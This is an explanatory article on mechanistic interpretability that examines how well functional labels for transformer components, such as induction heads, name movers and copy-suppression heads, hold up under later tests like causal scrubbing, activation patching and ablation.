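# How often do functional labels for neural network components survive later scrutiny?

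## What does a functional label claim about a component?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts. Researchers in this field often name a part after the job they think it does. They use "induction head" for a part that continues a repeated pattern, "name mover" for one that copies a person's name to where the network uses it, and "knowledge neuron" for one that stores a fact. Such a name is a functional label, or role label, and the part it names is a component. A component can be an attention head, a neuron, a layer, a learned feature or any other part of the network that researchers can study separately.

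### The parts of a transformer

Most of the well-known labels belong to transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. On the way from input to output the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. This is the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token itself, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it:

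final stream = token embedding + the sum, over all layers, of (attention output + MLP output)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information through it. The plus signs are what make functional labels tempting. If the final state is a total of separate contributions, it seems fair to ask what each component contributed. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat it as a reweighting of the contributions.)

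Attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model on which much of this research relies, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and "head 9.9" means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. At each position a head computes a query vector, and it compares this with a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the larger the attention weight. So queries and keys decide where a head looks or, in the usual term, what it attends to. Two other matrices, the value and output matrices, decide what the head then writes into the stream:

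output at position t = the sum, over positions s, of (attention weight from t to s) × (OV matrix) × (stream at s)

An attention head's OV matrix, the product of its output and value matrices, determines what the head reads from the tokens it attends to and what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stressed that this is completely separable from where the head attends. A label such as "name mover" therefore contains at least two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

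The other half of each layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction back to the stream, scaled by the result. Neurons are hard to name because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. To get around this, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal values from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit corresponds to a direction in those values, called a feature. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and write a description.

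A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### What the usual tests ask

The easiest test is to run the model on some text and see which tokens a head attends to. This shows the head's attention pattern only for that text, and it doesn't show what the head outputs or whether anything later in the model depends on that output.

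Probing tests whether a piece of information is present in a model's internal values. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from those values. A high score shows that the property is readable there, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it. The score may also partly reflect the probe's capacity to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a control task to check for this. Each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. The 26-point gap is a better guide to what the representation holds than the 97.2% score.

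Ablation tests whether the behaviour suffers when a component's contribution is removed. There are three common ways to replace the missing value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation as arbitrary, because later components may rely on the average value as a constant offset, and they found its results noisy. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference inputs. If a head always outputs some name, its average still carries the information that a name goes here, but not which name.

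The choice of replacement value affects how important a component appears. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) note that a replacement can hurt the model by deleting information it needed or by "spoofing" the later layers, which means feeding them misleading information. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance. To isolate it, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median head or MLP block, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All of these replacements remove everything the component carried about the particular input, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. A large drop in performance under zero ablation may therefore be mostly an artefact of the zeros.

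Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's value with the saved one, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows only which components handle the difference between the two prompts. If she replaces the Louvre prompt with an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure picks out components that track the language.

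The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a prompt where the behaviour fails into one where it succeeds shows what breaks the behaviour, and copying the other way shows what restores it. If either of two components is enough for the task, corrupting just one breaks nothing, so a researcher who tried only that direction could conclude that neither matters. Path patching is a finer version that changes a component's effect only along chosen routes. Causal scrubbing, a more demanding version, tests a whole explanation by swapping every value that the explanation treats as interchangeable. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results of any version hold only for the prompts tested.

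### Being in the circuit and being a name mover

Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 in the intact model. They then used path patching to replace what each head sends directly to the output with what it would send if the sentence contained three random names. The logit difference fell sharply when they patched head 9.9. This supports the identity claim that head 9.9 matters for the task, or, as people usually say, that it is in the circuit. It doesn't yet support the claim that the head moves names, because a head that lowered the wrong name's score without changing the right one's could cause the same fall.

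"Head 9.9 is a name mover" is a role claim. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that head 9.9 and two similar heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to. The attention weight on the right name averaged 0.59. Over 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction that raises that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. To test copying separately from attention, the researchers passed a name's representation straight through the head's OV matrix and checked whether the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, against less than 20% for an average head. This is the most convincing of the three results, because a coincidence between where the head attends and what it writes could not produce it.

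Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to standards of evidence, uses this head to distinguish a component's identity from its role, and calls moving from one to the other "the single most common silent overclaim" in the field. That seems a little harsh on Wang and colleagues, who tested the label and listed the checks they had skipped on some other heads for lack of time. But it's easy to see how this happens, since most work, according to *S^3martCirc* (2026), first locates the components that matter and then interprets them subjectively.

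A role claim goes beyond an identity claim in four respects:

- It says what the component reads. A name mover attends to names, and in these sentences to the name that occurs only once.
- It says what the component writes, here the name it attended to.
- It says on which inputs this happens. The attention figure for head 9.9 comes from sentences built on 15 templates, and "name mover" sounds like a claim about English. One way to press the point is to move a head's internal state into a different prompt and see whether its supposed job goes along, as Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did for other heads.
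- It suggests what the component does not do. Someone who hears "name mover" will assume that moving names is the head's main business, and not one of six things it does.

The last of these assumptions, that a component has only one role, is the weakest. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every attention head in GPT-2 small and estimates that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. The study was qualitative, so this figure is more a considered judgement than a measurement, but even a much lower one would cast doubt on labels that give a head a single role.

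### Wrong description or several jobs?

A component can do more than its label suggests in two different ways. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in an image model that fires on golden retrievers, and calls it a golden-retriever detector. Later it turns out to fire on spaniels and beagles too, because it responds to floppy, U-shaped ears. The neuron always responded to one feature, which the researcher described wrongly, and a better description covers every case. But if the neuron fires on golden retrievers and on car headlights, no single description covers both. The original label is true of part of what the neuron does, and the rest needs a separate label.

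*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, that appears to do several separate jobs, and another whose known job may be one case of a broader one. Earlier work had studied the first head for its part in computing the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, it also links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and links the pieces of long words. When linking years, it attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that its attention patterns hadn't revealed. The second head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It seems to help the model repeat earlier material by identifying which entity is about to come up. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that selecting answers and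 identifying entities are the same job, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description of that job precise enough to test.

### Five outcomes for a label

The difference between a wrong description and an incomplete one carries over to how labels fare under later tests. The examples below are invented.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Later tests confirm the label as stated. | A second team runs a "closing-bracket head" on ordinary code and prose. It attends to the last open bracket, raises the score of the matching one, and does little else. |
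| Narrowed | The label is true on fewer inputs, or of only part of the job. | A "plural head" makes verbs agree with their nouns, but only when the two are a few words apart. |
| Revised | A better description replaces the label. | The golden-retriever neuron becomes a floppy-ear neuron. |
| Overturned | Later evidence contradicts the label. | A "negation neuron" fires just as often on sentences without negation, once all the sentences are equally long. |
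| Untested | Nobody has checked the label independently. | A "rhyme head" rests entirely on the experiments in the paper that named it. |

These outcomes apply to the role claim. The identity claim can survive even when the role claim doesn't. For example, ablating the "negation neuron" might still damage the model's answers as the first paper reported. The line between revised and overturned is also less sharp than it looks in a table. "Floppy-ear neuron" counts as a revision because it explains why the neuron fired on retrievers, whereas nothing about negation explains the other neuron's behaviour. No census of functional labels exists, so any survival rate describes only the labels that somebody chose to check. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 call for a shared platform to track and audit such claims.

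## Do induction heads work as their label says?

Induction heads are probably the best-known components with a functional label. Elhage and colleagues described them in 2021, in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. When a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, an induction head raises the score of [B] as the next token. Suppose a model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and has just reached "urs" for the second time. A previous-token head in the first layer has copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of the first "ley" also holds the information that "urs" came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, matches the current "urs" against this information, attends to the first "ley", and raises the score of "ley" as the next token. It needs the previous-token head because the token "ley" doesn't itself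 show what preceded it.

A year later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the much broader suggestion that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict later text better by using earlier text in the same prompt, without any change to its weights. They suggested that in large models the heads would match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

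So people now use the label to make two claims. I will call them the copying claim, which is about how the heads find and copy a token, and the majority claim, which is about how much in-context learning they account for. A head could copy exactly as described and still contribute little to in-context learning.

For larger models, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. They fed a model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualified if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score. Any head that passes copies by definition, but how it finds the right token remains an open question.

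### How causal scrubbing works

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested the copying claim more strictly using a method called causal scrubbing. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, starts from the idea that if an explanation of a model is right, any two internal values that mean the same thing under that explanation are interchangeable.

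Suppose a toy model receives three numbers and should answer "true" if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the results, and component C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher may replace A's value with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. She may replace C's value with its value on any input. If the hypothesis is right, neither swap should worsen the model's performance.

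Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all at once:

1. Draw a diagram that pairs each important component with the quantity it supposedly computes, and shows which components feed which.
2. Pick a reference input at random and note its correct answer.
3. Work backwards from the output. For each important component, pick a random input that agrees with the reference on that component's quantity. That input then serves as the reference for the components further back.
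4. For everything that is unimportant under the hypothesis, take values from unrelated random inputs.
5. Run the model on this patchwork and compare its output with the correct answer from step 2. Repeat many times and average the loss, the standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability.

The reference input itself never enters the model. The result then goes on a scale between the original model and a baseline in which nothing relevant survives:

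loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

A score of 100% means the swaps did no damage on average. Chan and colleagues warn against reading the score as a true fraction of the model explained, since it can exceed 100% or fall below zero.

They replace values with values from other real inputs, rather than zeros or averages, to test whether a component carries relevant information about the current input. A value from another input keeps everything that is typical of the component and breaks only its connection with the current input. A low score may exaggerate the fault in an explanation because of the spoofing that Li and Janson described. A high score isn't proof either, and Chan and colleagues say the method can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis.

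### The standard account recovers 35%

The Redwood team tried the method on a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, the kind of model Elhage and colleagues had studied. They used attention patterns to pick out two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They measured the loss only after tokens where repeated patterns tend to predict the next token better than word-pair frequencies do. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with outputs from an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. This increase of 0.053 shows that the heads matter for these predictions, and an account of how they work has to explain it.

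The standard account contains three claims about where an induction head gets its inputs. The head's values, which determine what it copies, come directly from the tokens, not from the first layer's output. Its queries come only from the current token. Its keys come only from the previous-token head, which reads only the preceding token.

Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the loss, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, the three claims recovered only 35%. The scrubbed model's loss was about 0.194, closer to that of the model without working induction heads than to that of the original. The account is nearly right about what the heads copy, and its errors are mainly about how they find it.

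The team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the induction-heads paper and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently regarded the two-step story as a simplification. A reader who knows only the label can't tell how much it leaves out.

The team then refined the hypothesis four times.

| Version | What it adds or changes | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
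|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | – | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Refinement 1 | All first-layer heads contribute, but with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Refinement 2 | Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Refinement 3 | The previous-token head and the self-attending heads run unaltered for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
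| Refinement 4 | For queries, the self-attending heads act as if they attended only to the current token; keys as in refinement 2 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Refinement 1 is possible because first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. An induction head can learn to account for that change. Refinement 2 allows for longer matches. If the text contains [X][A][B] and later [X][A], the two matching tokens are stronger evidence that [B] comes next than a single match would be.

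Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, so their average attention pattern is a poor stand-in for their pattern on any particular text. In Refinement 3, the team therefore let these heads, along with the previous-token head, process the real text with no scrubbing. The score rose to 91%, but the team wasn't satisfied, because the hypothesis now specified very little about what those heads do. Exempting a component from scrubbing protects the score whatever the component does, so a hypothesis that exempted the whole model would score 100% without explaining anything.

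Refinement 4 replaces part of that exemption with a definite claim. In the first layer, a head that attends to another copy of "Democratic" reads the same token embedding as it would from the current "Democratic", so its output should be the same. The team therefore treated the self-attending heads as if they attended only to the current token. This lowered the score by five points, but the resulting explanation is better than the 91% version because it could have failed in more ways. One further adjustment brought the score to 89% by allowing for places where the previous-token head attends to other tokens, such as after quotation marks, "a" or "an".

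These results cover only two heads in one very small model, on tokens that favour induction, and the team thought the heads probably served other functions too. But the standard account should be most accurate in a small model without MLPs.

### When 72% is worse than a constant guess

It's hard to judge how good 86% is. The same team's results on a parenthesis checker give some idea of the test's difficulty. They had already analyzed this checker, a small three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In their account, two heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal, and a third checks whether every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one later in the string.

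This broad account recovered 88% of the loss. When the team added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, the recovered loss rose to 93%. Without that second run, the team could not have told from the 88% that anything was missing, because the quantity they had named correlates so closely with the one the heads compute.

More detailed claims scored lower. A position-by-position account of the third head's check recovered 77%, or 84% after the team corrected its description of an earlier head. Combining all the details gave 72%. In one variant, the team split the third head's input into parts and drew the parts from different strings. This made the hypothesis more specific and should have lowered the score, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the mixing had diluted misleading signals and that the gain wasn't legitimate.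 One remedy would be to let an adversary choose which of the permitted swaps to make.

A simpler objection to the 72% is that the scrubbed model did worse than a constant guess. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance gives a loss of 0.573, while the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. It could still score 72% because the team had set 0% at the loss with shuffled labels, 4.30, which is far above the constant guess's loss.

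One of the researchers conceded that the write-up should have included the comparison, but defended the result. The scrubbed model is still very confident when it is wrong, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the researcher predicted that simply rescaling its outputs would put it well ahead of the constant guess. The accuracy figures support this prediction, since the scrubbed model classified 82% of the strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. I think the defence shows that the explanation captures something, but it doesn't make 72% a valid measure of how much.

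This objection applies less to the induction result, because the 0% mark there was the loss with the induction heads ablated, and even the standard account did better than that.

### Copying in larger models

The two-head account is still standard. Barez and colleagues give it in their 2026 survey and add that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. These heads scored between 0.869 and 0.978 for attending to the right token, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Removing the top induction head significantly impaired copying in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP in the same layer did more damage than removing the head (2.16 against 1.41).

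Redundancy may explain some of this. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups attention heads using only the model's weights, then ablates the group that contains most of the induction heads. This removed nearly all of the model's advantage on a repeated block of random tokens. The five heads that behavioural tests had picked out accounted for only 60.8% of it. The rest depended on heads that had almost no effect when ablated one at a time. The result replicated in six models, but in the larger ones the group can include more than half of a layer's heads, so the result is weaker evidence about any particular head.

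There is also some evidence for the previous-token step in bigger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B and nine in OLMo 1B. The success rate at copying repeated random tokens fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia and from 1.00% to zero in OLMo, while ablating matched random heads didn't reduce it. But both rates were low to begin with, so they had little room to fall.

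### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never showed the jump. With an architecture that let a key include the previous token, one-layer models showed it too. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

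*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* grades its evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models, where it has no ablations. The paper also notes that in models with MLPs, in-context learning can come from interactions between MLP and attention layers. The damage from ablating a head in these models therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much that head contributes to in-context learning.

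*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the label. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads as explanations of few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. Many people mean this by "in-context learning". The combined output of function-vector heads acts as a compact representation of the task. For example, adding the function vector for antonyms to a model's internal values tends to make the model produce antonyms even without useful examples in the prompt.

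To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score. They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the heads on 19 tasks they had not used to find them.

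The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An ordinary ablation of induction heads therefore also removes heads that partly act as function-vector heads. So the researchers ablated the top induction heads while sparing any in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa.

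In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as the models got larger. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because few-shot accuracy and Olsson and colleagues' measure are both called in-context learning.

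Both of these ablations spare heads that score highly on both counts, so the experiment can't show which of their two functions matters. It shows that heads that do induction and little else contribute almost nothing to few-shot learning in the larger models, which doesn't mean that induction is unimportant.

How these heads develop during training leaves the question open. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt favor the conjecture that learning induction is a step toward learning the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider the possibility that these heads perform both functions and that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads, but they find this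 harder to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have no significant induction score.

One suggested further test is to interfere with induction heads during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports something close to this. It uses a training regime called HAPAX, in which tokens that an induction circuit could predict don't count towards the loss, so training rewards copying less. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and didn't go through the usual abrupt change, but they could still learn few-shot tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt. This weakens the argument from timing and counts somewhat against the stepping-stone conjecture, although the models did retain some induction heads.

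Induction heads and function-vector heads have similarly distinct roles in newer architectures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a baseline model with one that gains layers during training and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did. In the grown and looped models, however, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads for predicting tokens late in a long text.

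### Copying tokens and copying words

Olsson and colleagues suggested that literal copying by induction heads is a special case of a more general operation the same heads perform. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that passed the test for induction on random tokens and also helped to translate or to match abstract patterns. One of these heads attended to the next word of a sentence in another language.

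Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words and found that they are mostly different from the familiar induction heads. Their test uses words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. At the last token before "waxwing" should repeat, the researchers copied one head's output into a version of the prompt with a different first half. They then checked whether this made "ax" more likely after "w". If it did, the head was probably carrying the whole word, because its output was taken before the second "w" appeared. They called such heads concept induction heads, and the familiar kind token induction heads.

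In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, heads' scores for token copying and concept copying were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Token heads attended to the next token, and concept heads to the end of the next word. The separation isn't complete, since one head in Llama-2-7B ranked third for token copying but also attended to the ends of words.

The researchers then ablated each kind while the model worked through lists of ten words. Without concept heads, it got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy verbatim. Without token heads, it could still translate and copy English words but failed to copy nonsense. When Llama-3-8B was asked to copy a Python loop with 32 token heads removed, it wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension. The pattern held in three of the four models and was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

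Concept heads and function-vector heads are related, but they seem to carry different information. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Moving the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. In both Llama models, though, the top concept head was also the top function-vector head.

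Some of the "fuzzy" copying that Olsson and colleagues hoped to credit to induction heads is therefore done by heads that their test on random tokens isn't designed to find. Extending the label to cover both kinds of head, as the name "concept induction head" does, would make the majority claim easier to defend, but it would no longer be a claim about the heads that the original definition picked out.

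### Writers and cancellers

The rival label has also needed correction. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that respond to a prompt's examples in three Pythia models. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is above 7", and the model had to label a fifth pair. The rules came from two families, so there were six combinations of model and rule family.

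Wang changed the rule behind the examples and measured how much each head directly pushed the output towards the right answer. Heads that pushed towards it are "writers", and heads that pushed away from it are "cancellers". The six combinations produced 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, some for the same head on both tasks. On 500 new prompts per combination, setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in every combination, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Setting the writers' outputs to zero lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points.

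In one case the two groups almost exactly offset each other. Removing the writers from Pythia-410M shifted the log-probability difference between the right and wrong answers by −0.25, removing the cancellers shifted it by +0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Someone who ablated only the whole set would have concluded that these heads did nothing. Yin and Steinhardt also ablated heads in groups, so the small effect they found from removing induction heads could in principle be due to heads offsetting each other.

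A head's role can also change with the task, so "canceller" describes what a head does on a particular task. One group of cancellers from the number task supported the right answer on the antonym task, where that answer's score fell by 1.56 without them.

These results warrant some caution. The models did poorly on the tasks, choosing the right answer from two options only 54.6% to 60.8% of the time. Wang also didn't select heads by the standard rule for function-vector heads, and hasn't established how much the selected set overlaps with the standard one. The results also depend on the method of ablation. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy on one family of rules rose by 4.0 to 8.8 points, which is odd if those heads support the right answer.

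### An outcome for each claim

I count the copying claim as revised. Induction heads do attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise its score, so the label holds if it means only this behaviour. But a better description has replaced the original account of how the heads find that token. In the new description, the heads match longer stretches of text and use contributions from more of the first layer. The evidence for it is good in one two-layer model, but nobody has shown that it fits a large model.

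The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning still holds for small models without MLPs, for which Olsson and colleagues had strong evidence from the start. In larger models, induction heads help to predict the later parts of a text, but few-shot learning depends mainly on other heads. The largest model in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison had 7 billion parameters, so the claim is untested for today's frontier models.

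## Which labels in the indirect-object circuit have held?

Induction heads are also part of the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes and labeled each class by its function. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for finding circuits, calls this task the most replicated in the field, so the circuit's labels have probably faced more later tests than most.

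### How the circuit finds "Mary"

Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and John is the subject. Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit carries out an algorithm with three steps: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left.

The first steps take place at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where it occurred. Induction heads reach the same result less directly. They rely on the previous-token heads to attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

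The other heads work at the last word, "to", where the model has to predict a name. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pass the signal to three name movers. The signal makes the name movers attend less to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary". Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Eight backup name movers copy the right name if the regular name movers are missing.

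Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. The three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, all passed the same tests of attention and copying. For the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, the researchers reversed the copying test, checking whether a name sent through a head's OV matrix ended up among the five lowest-scoring tokens. It did in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head.

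To find what influences the name movers, Wang and colleagues used path patching on the name movers' queries, which determine where they attend. Four heads had notably large effects, and patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention back towards the first "John", which is the evidence for the label "S-inhibition". The researchers then tested altered sentences to separate two signals in these heads' output: a token signal that identifies the name to avoid and a position signal that identifies the place to avoid. The position signal had the greater effect, and together the two accounted for the whole difference in the name movers' attention to the two names.

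The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with an altered position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much.

There is less evidence for the labels on these earlier heads. On random tokens, the duplicate-token heads did attend to earlier copies of the current token, but Wang and colleagues didn't check whether they copy its position. The induction heads passed the usual test on repeated random tokens. But in this circuit the model uses their output as a pointer to the first "John", while the label describes a head that predicts the next token. The researchers noted the difference and left the mechanism for later work.

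### Name movers can copy more than names

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested the name movers without running the model on any text. Like Wang and colleagues' copying test, their method passes a token through a head's OV matrix and looks at which tokens score highest. To test a head for a relation such as country to capital, they take pairs such as "Egypt" and "Cairo" and count how often passing in the first puts the second near the top. For name copying, both members of the pair are the same name. They treat a head as implementing a relation if it succeeds on at least 15% of the pairs.

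All of the name movers and negative name movers met the criteria for copying or suppressing names, as did 25 other heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work hadn't labelled this way. The method also found other functions in every head that earlier work had labelled.

These results describe what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but not where it attends, and 15% is a lenient threshold. Some of the 25 extra heads may never copy a name in an IOI sentence, and the extra functions of the name movers still need to be confirmed on real text. But the scores predict behaviour in at least one other model. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest scores for name copying cut accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%. Removing random heads left it at 100%, and accuracy on control tasks didn't fall.

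The label "name mover" therefore describes what these heads do in IOI sentences, but it covers only part of what they can do.

### From negative name movers to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers, which lower the model's score for the correct answer, make its predictions less confident because a confident mistake increases the loss more than a cautious one. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and described its role more broadly.

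McDougall and colleagues give the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression. In the IOI sentence, the head does the same to a correct prediction. The name movers have raised the score of "Mary", which appears earlier in the text, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score, though not by enough to change the answer.

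The researchers tested what the head writes and where it attends separately. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. To test attention, they gave the head a query containing only the direction for predicting a particular token, and compared it with every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so a head that only matched similar vectors could also have produced this result. But the matching was less reliable when the query came from the token's input representation, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

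They then measured how much of the head's effect this mechanism covers. At each position they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From that output they kept only the part that lowers the score of the token attended to. Averages replaced the rest. They compared the result with an ablation that replaced all of the head's direct output with its average, and used KL divergence to measure how far each version's predictions departed from the original model's (zero means no difference):

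effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept / divergence with the head's output averaged)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. Restricting only where the head could attend preserved 95.2% of it, while restricting only what the head could write preserved 81.1%. So most of the unexplained part is in what the head writes, which must do something besides lower the copied token's score. The account also doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

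Still, this is much better evidence than most role claims have, because it covers the kind of text the model trained on and measures how much the label leaves unexplained. The label also explains observations outside the IOI task. Head 10.7 ranks first among the heads of GPT-2 small both for suppressing copies in IOI sentences and for "anti-induction", lowering the score of the token that an induction head would raise.

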